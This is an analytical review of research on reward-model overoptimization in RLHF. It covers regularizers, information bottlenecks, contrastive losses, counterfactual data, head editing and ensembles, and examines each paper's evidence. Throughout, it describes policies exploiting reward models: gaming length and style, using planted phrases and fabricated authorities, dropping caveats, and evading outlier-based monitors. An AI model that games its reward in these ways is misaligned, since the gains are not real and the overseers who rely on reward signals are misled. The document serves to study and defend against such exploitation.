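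If all the hidden-state norms grew by the same factor, every ranking would stay the same. Hong and colleagues argue that uneven growth can give some answers extreme scores whatever their quality, and they call the resulting dispersion of norms the main source of "over-optimization". But they use that word for a different problem, in which the reward model's accuracy keeps improving on comparisons like its training data while it stalls or falls on unfamiliar ones. This is overfitting by the reward model, and it can happen without any policy.

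### A penalty on the average score

Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which adds one term to the loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

The average covers both answers in every pair, and λ is 0.001 in most of the experiments. Hong and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on extreme scores, but the formula doesn't quite do that. Its gradient depends on the batch average, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty, and every score in a batch gets the same push. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the penalty equals

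(average score overall)² + (variance of the pairs' average scores) / B

BSR centers the scores on zero. It also discourages the model from scoring both answers to one prompt high and both answers to another prompt low, though only weakly, since B was 128. The Bradley-Terry loss does neither. Hidden-state norms varied much less with BSR and stayed in a similar range on unfamiliar data, but why the penalty has this effect is less clear than the paper suggests.

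To test generalization, the researchers used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They built four test sets by varying whether the prompts were new and whether the answers came from language models that had contributed to the training data. The first row of the table shows accuracy, and the others show Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. All four reward models have 3 billion parameters.

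| Test set | Qwen, standard | Qwen, BSR | Llama, standard | Llama, BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, same answer sources | 85.0% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| New prompts, same answer sources | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.679 | 0.702 |
| Same prompts, new answer sources | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| New prompts, new answer sources | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.631 |

Answers from new sources hurt every model more than new prompts did. This matters for overoptimization because a policy under training is a new source of answers. BSR helped little on familiar comparisons and somewhat more on unfamiliar ones. It made almost no difference anywhere with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

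### Same overall accuracy, different mistakes

The results on RM-Bench are more informative. Style favors the worse answer in the benchmark's hard comparisons but not in its easy ones. Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the Skywork preference data with different values of λ.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
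| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%, while the gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 41 points to 26. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both, so BSR seems to have weakened the preference for long, well-formatted answers without improving the judgment of content. The standard model is a checkpoint from the Skywork team, so its training may have differed in other ways. But the model with λ = 0.0001 scored almost the same as the standard model, which suggests the trend comes from the penalty.

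They also measured how many directions the hidden states use, with a quantity called effective rank. The calculation puts the hidden states for a whole dataset into one matrix and finds its singular values, which measure how much the data extend along each independent direction. With p as each direction's share of the total,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p)

Effective rank is 10 if ten directions have equal shares, and 1.4 if two directions have shares of 90% and 10%. The standard reward model had an effective rank of 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With BSR, it was 33.5 on the training data and 33.6 on RM-Bench.

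Hong and colleagues interpret the standard model's jump in effective rank as a sign of overfitting, because unfamiliar answers vary in directions that the training data hardly used. This is reasonable, but the two models have nearly the same effective rank on RM-Bench, so the difference lies in how compactly they represent their training data. Effective rank is also calculated without the reward head, so it includes variation at right angles to w, which has no effect on the score.

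### What BSR did for policies

For the main policy test, Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. They used a KL penalty and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with BSR.

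Higher accuracy can't easily explain this. On new prompts and new answer sources, the test closest to policy training, BSR raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from about 79.4% to 80.5%. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only error, this improvement would raise gold reward by about 3% at a given pressure. The result looks like a delay, but Hong and colleagues describe the plateau in terms of training progress, so smaller scores could have the same effect by moving the policy more slowly.

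The second test used the 8-billion-parameter reward models and AlpacaEval 2.0, with a win rate that corrects for answer length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with BSR | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper's abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate with answers 40% shorter. The 7% is relative, and the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be noise. The drop in length is much too large to be noise, and it fits the RM-Bench results, since a reward model with a weaker preference for long answers rewards a policy less for writing them. The reward model in this run used λ = 0.001 and had 52.1% accuracy on hard comparisons. Hong and colleagues did not train a policy with the model that reached 55.7%.

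### A bottleneck between the answer and the score

BSR leaves the hidden state free to encode anything. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much information can reach the reward at all. They insert a short vector of latent variables between the language model and the score, and training maximizes

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

Here X stands for the answers, S for their latent vectors and Y for which answer people chose. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is high when the latent vectors predict people's choices. The second measures how much information the latent vectors contain about the answers beyond what the choice provides, and c sets how heavily the objective penalizes that extra information.

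Neither term can be computed directly, so training optimizes a bound. For each latent variable, the network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws a random value from that bell curve. The first term becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with scores that a small network computes from the random values. The second becomes a penalty on every latent variable:

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

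The penalty is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every answer, in which case the variable is pure noise. To carry information, a variable needs a μ that differs between answers, which raises the penalty. If the variable's overall spread stays at 1, halving σ adds 0.69 nats to the penalty on average. Training therefore favors keeping information only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty.

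The bottleneck therefore discards details that don't help predict the labels, such as quirks of individual training answers. But if people usually chose the longer answer, length helps predict Y, so the first term rewards keeping it. The objective treats information as irrelevant only when it doesn't help predict the labels, whether or not it affects the answer's quality.

The policy results were still strong. Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with up to 1.4 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. With the standard proxy, gold reward fell as KL divergence grew, and the fall was worse when they flipped a quarter of the labels. With InfoRM, gold and proxy reward both rose until the end of training, with or without flipped labels, so the point at which gold reward would start to fall is unknown. Adding a KL penalty to the standard setup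 helped up to a weight of 0.001 and made the results worse at higher weights, and no weight did as well as InfoRM.

They also trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human preference data and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. The table shows how often the policy trained with InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
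|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% / 12.0% | 54.2% / 13.3% | 45.1% / 23.5% | 70.4% / 11.6% |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 49.0% / 19.5% | 44.3% / 11.4% | 38.5% / 26.3% | 68.6% / 9.8% |

GPT-4 had no part in training these reward models, so its judgments are a useful check on the gold curves. The advantage was smallest on AlpacaFarm, whose prompts came from outside the training data.

Other researchers have had mixed results with InfoRM. Duan and colleagues trained it from the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 comparisons and measured 83.9% accuracy on HHH-Alignment, about 14 points above the standard reward model and 5 above GRM. But when they used InfoRM to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the policy's average score across eight benchmarks barely changed, going from 67.5 to 67.4.

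### Detecting exploitation from outliers

InfoRM's latent space can also help detect when a policy is exploiting the reward model. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag answers that showed signs of exploitation, such as excessive caution, repetition or ignoring the request. Most of the flagged answers lay far from the starting policy's answers in the latent space.

The Cluster Separation Index turns this into a warning signal. It groups the current policy's answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from the starting policy, multiplies that distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM, it remained low throughout. Computing the index requires InfoRM's latent space, but developers can use it to monitor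 a policy they are training with a different reward model.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the clusters with a statistical test. They calculate the mean m and covariance matrix C of the starting policy's latent vectors, and then a squared distance for each new answer:

D² = (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given displacement as larger in directions where the starting policy's answers vary little. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, D² has a known distribution. The researchers flag an answer when a distance at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time under the starting policy. They measure how severe the exploitation is by the share of answers flagged. They report the same pattern of outliers for four language models and 15 datasets.

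However, a policy that learned to write unusually good answers would also move away from its starting point, so distance alone doesn't show whether a policy is exploiting the reward model or improving. GPT-4's flags suggest that most outliers in these runs were bad, but that may not be true for every task.

The 2025 paper also uses the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning, which raised win rates further. This penalty restrains the policy, as a KL penalty does, so the additional gain isn't evidence of a better representation in the reward model.

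### Hiding part of the representation from the reward head

CausalRM extends InfoRM by splitting the latent variables into two groups. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, let the reward head read 128 variables and hide the other 512 from it. (They are a different team from the developers of GRM.) Besides the preference loss and an information penalty on each group, training has two further parts:

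- A decoder tries to reconstruct the original hidden state from both groups together, which stops training from simply throwing information away.
- An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the hidden group, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

Features like length are meant to end up in the hidden group, where they can't affect the score, but the objective doesn't clearly send them there. If length predicts people's choices, the adversary can use it, so training pushes the encoder to move length out of the hidden group. The decoder still needs that information, so it has to go into the group that the reward head reads. Only the information penalty on that group discourages this. Yang and colleagues prove that the reward-relevant factors can be recovered, but the proof relies on assumptions about the data that may not hold in practice.

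In tests, CausalRM did depend less on such features. On math solutions, the standard deviation of average scores across length bands was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for a version with a single group. In another test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, but to 30% of each in the test data. Accuracy on familiar prompts was lower than for models trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

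Yang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with PPO and used the correctness of its final answers as the gold reward. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons | Correct answers, familiar problems | Correct answers, unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | n/a | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
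| InfoRM | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

With the standard reward model and InfoRM, correctness declined during training while proxy reward did not. With CausalRM, correctness and proxy reward moved together. On dialogue prompts from the training distribution, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with CausalRM in 54.8% of cases and the one trained with the standard reward model in 12.1%. Two other judges gave similar results.

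The policy trained with InfoRM collapsed even though InfoRM ranked comparisons almost as accurately as the standard model did. The collapse was partly a formatting failure, since the policy increasingly left out the boxed final answer that the checker looks for. InfoRM's settings may also have been a poor fit for math. Yang and colleagues set the weight on its information penalty to 0.1, as its developers advised, but used 0.001 for CausalRM and found that CausalRM's accuracy drops at 0.01.

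This difference also weakens their evidence for splitting the representation. They report that removing the split lowers accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons by 3.1 points, but the version without the split has the same scores as InfoRM on every math test. If the two are the same reward model, the much heavier penalty may explain some or all of the 3.1-point drop.

### Sparse factors that can only add to the score

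Duan and colleagues propose another restriction in their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM). Instead of w · h, the score is

r = θ · Φ

where θ lists how strongly each factor is present in the answer and Φ lists how much each factor counts for all answers. No entry in either list can be negative, and training pulls most of them toward zero. A score is therefore a sum of relatively few positive contributions, which researchers can inspect one by one. A flaw can't subtract points directly. It can lower the score only by weakening some factor.

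With 40,000 comparisons and the original Gemma model, BNRM was 74.2% accurate in distribution and 83.6% accurate on HHH-Alignment, gains of 5.4 and 13.3 points over the standard model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the correlation between score and answer length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy there rose by less than 3 points, to about 36%, which is still far below chance, so length was evidently not the only feature that misled the reward model.

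Duan and colleagues tested BNRM by training two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight benchmarks, but the averages they give for the starting policies don't match the individual scores. Using the individual scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks, one of which is the trivia test TriviaQA, where the score rose from 33% to 72%. For the second policy, four of the five competing reward models produced a higher average than BNRM.

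GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy in 50% of cases and its starting version in 22%. This shows that training helped, but not that BNRM was responsible, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained with a standard reward model. The closest evidence for a delay is a best-of-n test in which gold reward declined at high KL divergence with the standard proxy but not with BNRM.

### Norms, irrelevant information or ordinary regularization

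Hong and colleagues base their claim that dispersed norms cause the problem partly on a comparison of BSR with three alternative losses. One of these pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which should spread the norms further. It lowered accuracy, as their hypothesis predicts. But it also requires every chosen answer to outscore every rejected answer, even across different prompts, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the norms.

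Another loss stops rewarding a gap once it is wide enough. On answers from new sources, it helped slightly with Llama models and hurt with Qwen models, though it should have helped consistently if ever-wider gaps were the main problem. The last loss divides each gap by the combined size of the two scores, so that their magnitude doesn't matter. It did worse than the standard loss on every test, but it also caps the predicted probability of a correct choice at 80%, so its failure is weak evidence about norms.

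The case for blaming irrelevant information has a similar gap. The penalty in InfoRM and CausalRM contains μ², so it limits both the size of the latent vectors and the information they carry. When Yang and colleagues removed both information penalties from CausalRM, accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons fell by 11.0 points, compared with 4.1 when they removed the adversary and 2.5 when they removed the decoder. The penalties clearly matter, but without them the latent vectors can both carry more information and grow larger, so the experiment doesn't show which change lowered accuracy.

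Ordinary regularization could explain much of the improvement too. InfoRM, CausalRM and BNRM all add random noise to the representation during training, which makes it harder to memorize individual comparisons. Memorization does the most harm when data is scarce or mislabeled, and Duan and colleagues found the largest gains under those conditions. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched a standard model trained on 20,000. GRM also improved accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons, and its text-generation loss requires the hidden state to encode more, so restriction can't be the only way to get this benefit.

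The ablations of CausalRM measure only the reward model's accuracy and its sensitivity to planted or irrelevant features. Hong and colleagues trained policies only with BSR and the standard loss. Researchers would have to optimize policies against the partial versions as well to find out which ingredient changes the gold reward curve. The most direct test of the norm hypothesis would compare reward models that have equal accuracy and equally spread scores but differ in how much their hidden-state norms vary.

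## Do contrastive objectives help?

InfoRM and similar methods restrict what the hidden state can encode. Contrastive learning instead arranges hidden states relative to one another, pulling those of related items together and pushing those of unrelated items apart. For an item with hidden state h, a common version of the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(h, h₊)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h, hⱼ)/τ) ]

Here h₊ is the hidden state of a related item, and the sum runs over h₊ and the unrelated items in the batch. The function sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A smaller τ makes the loss depend more on the unrelated items most similar to h.

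The Bradley-Terry loss also compares two answers, but it depends only on the gap between their scores, w · (h₊ − h₋), where h₊ and h₋ now belong to the chosen and rejected answers. A contrastive loss depends on the direction of the whole hidden state vector but not its size, so it doesn't push hidden states to grow. However, the reward head still scores answers along a single direction, so a contrastive loss can move good and bad answers apart in other directions without changing how the model ranks them. If training treats chosen and rejected answers as unrelated, any feature that distinguishes them can lower the loss, including answer length.

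### Training hidden states toward a goal

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) borrows an idea from robotics and navigation, where a network learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal. For a language model, the action is the next token and the goal is a good finished answer. The hidden state of a half-written answer should then be closer to the goal if the answer is likely to turn out well.

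For each comparison, training draws two random pairs of tokens. The related pair is an earlier token i and a later token j from the chosen answer, with the later one serving as the goal. The unrelated pair is any token m from the chosen answer and any token n from the rejected one. The contrastive loss is

−log σ(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)) − log(1 − σ(sim(hₘ, h′ₙ)))

where σ is the logistic function and h′ is a hidden state from the rejected answer. Training adds this, with a weight λ, to the Bradley-Terry loss. (The paper prints the contrastive term without its minus signs, which would train the opposite.) The method needs no labels beyond the usual preferences. But two tokens from one answer also share its wording and style, so some of what the loss rewards may have little to do with correctness.

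After training, Nath and colleagues averaged the final hidden states of all the chosen answers in the training data to get a single goal state. They used an answer's similarity to this state as a second measure of quality, discarding unpromising solutions before taking a majority vote among 50. This raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 55.6% to 59.6%.

The reward scores improved too. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect math solutions and measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores above a random incorrect one. The contrastive loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks related to the training data, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%.

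They also trained policies with PPO, using the correctness of the final answer as the gold reward. The policy trained with the contrastive reward model was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on average than the one trained with the standard reward model. Training with the standard reward model lowered the policy's accuracy on four of seven benchmarks, while training with the contrastive one raised it on all seven.

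Those four declines could be overoptimization that the contrastive loss prevented. They could also come from training on a narrow set of problems, since direct preference training, which has no separate reward model, lowered accuracy on all five of the less familiar benchmarks. The results are averaged over four runs but cover only the end of training, so we can't tell whether correctness peaked earlier with either reward model.

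Contrastive objectives may also introduce a new weakness. Nath and colleagues found that unfinished answers can score highly if they look likely to succeed, so a policy might learn to exploit this by writing promising beginnings.

### Contrastive losses without preference labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed that chosen and rejected answers had heavily overlapping hidden states in a standard reward model. One of their remedies, SimCSE, runs the same answer through the network twice, with different random parts switched off each time. It treats the two hidden states as related and all others in the batch as unrelated, so it needs no preference labels. Another, SwAV, sorts hidden states into clusters and trains the network to predict the cluster of one version of an answer from the other version. The team applied both methods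 to the answers' hidden states and, separately, to the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' hidden states, h₊ − h₋.

In PPO runs with no KL penalty, the contrastive reward models gave steadier rewards than the standard one, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies slightly better. SimCSE applied directly to the answers did best overall. A steady proxy reward is weak evidence of robustness, and the experiment has no gold reward curve, so the main evidence is GPT-4's slight preference for the policies trained with contrastive reward models.

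### Contrasting matched answers

Newer methods more carefully select which answers to compare. If two answers differ in only one respect, a reward model can learn whether that difference should matter. Most of these methods keep the Bradley-Terry loss or a close variant and change the training pairs or their weights.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) adds training pairs that use answers borrowed from other prompts. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied. A long, well-formatted answer that won its original comparison therefore loses to an answer written for the new prompt, so length and formatting predict the winner less well. After easy pairs were filtered out, the additions increased the dataset from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%,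 although accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points.

The paper includes a proof that the new pairs remove the influence of features unrelated to the prompt. But a reward model can satisfy every pair and still favor length, if it rewards length only in on-topic answers. A policy that stays on topic could then gain reward by writing more. In practice, RRM greatly reduced the preference for length. In best-of-n, it picked answers averaging 1,770 characters, compared with about 3,000 for the standard reward model.

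RRM also reports some evidence from two levels of optimization pressure. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for answer length.

| Reward model | n | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| RRM | 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% |
| Standard | 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% |
| RRM | 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% |

RRM's lead grew with n, as we would expect if RRM delays overoptimization. But the uncorrected lead grew only from about 3 points to 5, and neither reward model's results had started to decline by n = 64. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by another team, also reports that this kind of augmentation is effective.

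Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adds pairs of answers that differ in quality. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new answers, a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote them, RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.2%, and accuracy on the transformed inputs of reWordBench rose from 60.0% to 67.9%.

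Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model in best-of-n and had GPT-4 judge the selected answers. Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. They interpret the growing margin as evidence of robustness to rare flaws. But ties fell from 58% to 33% over the same range, probably because the two reward models pick the same answer less often when there are more candidates. Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that had a winner at both values of n, so its advantage did not clearly grow with optimization pressure. Even 32 candidates are too few to test for rare flaws. Crome also kept a lead on grade-school math problems as n increased.

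CARP, from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measures how well an answer fits the intention behind the prompt. A decoder learns to reconstruct the prompt's hidden state from the answer's, using four answers to each prompt so that it relies on what they have in common. The squared reconstruction error s is low when the answer fits. The reward model then trains on

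−log σ( r₊ − r₋ + k(s₊ − s₋) )

where k is a weight. If the model can fit this loss perfectly, its score equals the ordinary score minus k · s, so answers that stray from the prompt lose points.

The decoder was no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but it recognized the original answer 87.7% of the time when the alternative was a longer or more flattering rewrite. CARP raised a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. When two answers had the same content but different lengths, the standard model preferred the shorter one only 24.6% of the time. With CARP, this rose to 48.0%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference for either length. The model with CARP also preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted off topic 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%.

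These improvements had little effect on best-of-8 selection. The length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the uncorrected rate did not change. CARP was also slightly less accurate on safety comparisons, because a proper refusal departs from the request in the prompt. Lu and colleagues warn that the score can favor answers that are on topic but false. A policy could presumably also lower s by restating the question in every answer. The rewrite tests don't cover this possibility.

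*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rule-based edits to change the style of the chosen answer while keeping its content. If an edit greatly changes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, that comparison gets less weight in training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The method worked only when the weights were recalculated throughout training. Calculating them once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.5%. A reward model's weak points evidently change as it learns, so fixed weights can quickly go out of date.

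### Removing exploits from the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses matched answers to edit a trained reward model. It first introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and an exploiting one, covering 13 types of exploit. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each sound answer, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark.

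Eight public reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs, but each had clear weaknesses. A 3-billion-parameter version of GRM, which also learns to generate text, scored the sound answer higher in only 21.4% of pairs where the other answer left out caveats.

For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four legal and policy exploits that it handles worst. For every targeted type, it takes the training pairs that the model ranks wrongly and averages the difference between the hidden states of the exploiting and sound answers. These averages span a small subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, the new reward head is

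w_new = w − αPw

The rest of the network stays the same. With α = 1, the reward head no longer responds to the targeted directions. But the chosen α was larger for every model, from 1.10 to 2.50, which reverses its response. At 2.50, the reward head penalizes movement in those directions 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it. A policy could then gain reward by reversing the original exploit, perhaps by adding needless caveats instead of removing useful ones.

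In the paper's full results, the share of targeted pairs ranked correctly rose by an average of 24 points across the eight models, from 62% to 86%, although the paper's text gives 21.1 points. On the other types of exploit, the average gain was 1 point, and three models got worse. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by about 5 points, but the researchers also used RM-Bench to choose α, so that gain is probably somewhat inflated.

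### Why resisting a list is different from resisting a search

The table compares the methods. Gains are in percentage points.

| Method | General comparisons | Known exploits | Gold reward under rising pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-state loss | +2.3 | Not tested | No, only final correctness |
| RRM | +3.5 | Picked fewer answers with a planted phrase | Two levels, n = 8 and n = 64, with an AI judge |
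| Crome | +4.5 | +7.9 on reWordBench | Up to n = 32, with an AI judge |
| CARP | +3.6 | +23.4 on length, +14.2 on topic | No, only n = 8 |
| DynaCF (4 billion parameters) | +2.3 | +8.7 on hard RM-Bench | No |
| HARVE | Not tested | +24 on targeted types, +1 on others | No |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between how accurately it predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's answers. Testing the reward model on a list of exploits measures neither accuracy. The score is an average over the flaws that someone thought to include, but a policy can exploit the reward model through a single flaw that remains.

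Fixing known flaws can still help. Suppose a reward model has 20 flaws, each triggered by 0.01% of the starting policy's answers and each adding 1 point to the score, while all other answers score the same. If developers fix 19 of them, the number of best-of-n candidates needed for an even chance of including an answer that triggers a remaining flaw rises from about 350 to about 6,900, a delay of 3 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. But under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives answers that trigger unfixed flaws 98% of the time before the fixes and still does so 69% of the time afterward.

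The size of the delay depends on how much of the policy's exploiting behavior the list covers, and these tests provide little evidence about that. GPT-5-mini wrote many of the flaws in RewardHackBench, and those in RRM were planted by hand. Neither set shows which flaws a policy would find first, or how often it would write them after thousands of training steps. HARVE gained 24 points on targeted exploits but only 1 point on the rest, which suggests that repairs may not extend far beyond the list.

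In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe most existing defenses as static, although the problem is dynamic. They instead train one model to search for exploits and another, partly with a contrastive loss, to recognize those exploits from the reward model's hidden states.

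## Do ensembles of reward models help?

In an ensemble, developers train several reward models and combine their scores, so one model's mistake counts for less unless the others share it. This can help with flaws nobody has found yet, whereas fixing flaws one at a time requires finding them first.

### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

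- Mean: (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- Mean minus variance: mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean)²

Here λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with five ensemble members and λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
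| Bad, overrated by one member | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad, overrated by all members | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the members' scores ranks the answer that only one member overrates above the good answer. The other two rules avoid this mistake, but all three rules give their highest score to the answer that every member overrates.

Even the mean weakens one member's error. If only one of five members overrates an answer by half a point, the mean overrates it by 0.1 points. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the answer's relative probability is then 2.7 times what it should be, instead of about 150 times with that member alone. But the mean includes every member's errors in weakened form.

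The minimum and the variance also require the reward models' scores to be comparable. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its Bradley-Terry loss, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different amount. These shifts can change which answer has the highest minimum score, though not which has the highest mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty, (r₊ + r₋)², that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

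Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can flag answers unlike the training data. The models all learn from the same comparisons, so training pushes their scores together on answers similar to those in the data. On other answers, their scores depend partly on accidents such as the initial weights. In PPO runs by Coste and colleagues with a quarter of the training labels flipped, the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean score. It grew by about 20% when a variance penalty was added.

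### The cost of correlated errors

Suppose each member's score equals true quality plus an error with variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(1/k²) · (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The table gives the results as fractions of σ², the error variance of one member.

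| Correlation ρ | Error variance, five members | Error variance, unlimited members | Expected disagreement, five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

When the correlation between members' errors (ρ) is 0.8, five members are barely better than one, and adding more hardly helps. If quality and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, using five members instead of one raises gold reward at a given n by 21% when ρ is 0.2 and by 4% when it is 0.8. Reducing this kind of noise makes gold reward rise faster, but to delay overoptimization, an ensemble also has to reduce the errors that cause gold reward to decline.

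The last column comes from *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which shows that disagreement measures only the part of the error that members don't share. In each row, the error variance of the five members' mean and their disagreement add up to 1. So among ensembles whose members are equally inaccurate, the one whose members agree most has the least reliable mean.

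Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member gives lists an extra point, the scores look the same whether or not lists deserve it. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as verified answers or human judgments.

In one study, four evaluators from more than one model family were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation may be lower, because the study measured errors against another learned evaluator, and that evaluator's mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

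### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five members, which were trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among human annotators.

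They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles finished with about 30% more gold reward than single reward models with clean labels and about 75% more with noisy ones. The paper's abstract gives 70% as the largest improvement. Gold reward never declined for ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty, but it did decline for those that used the mean score when the labels were noisy.

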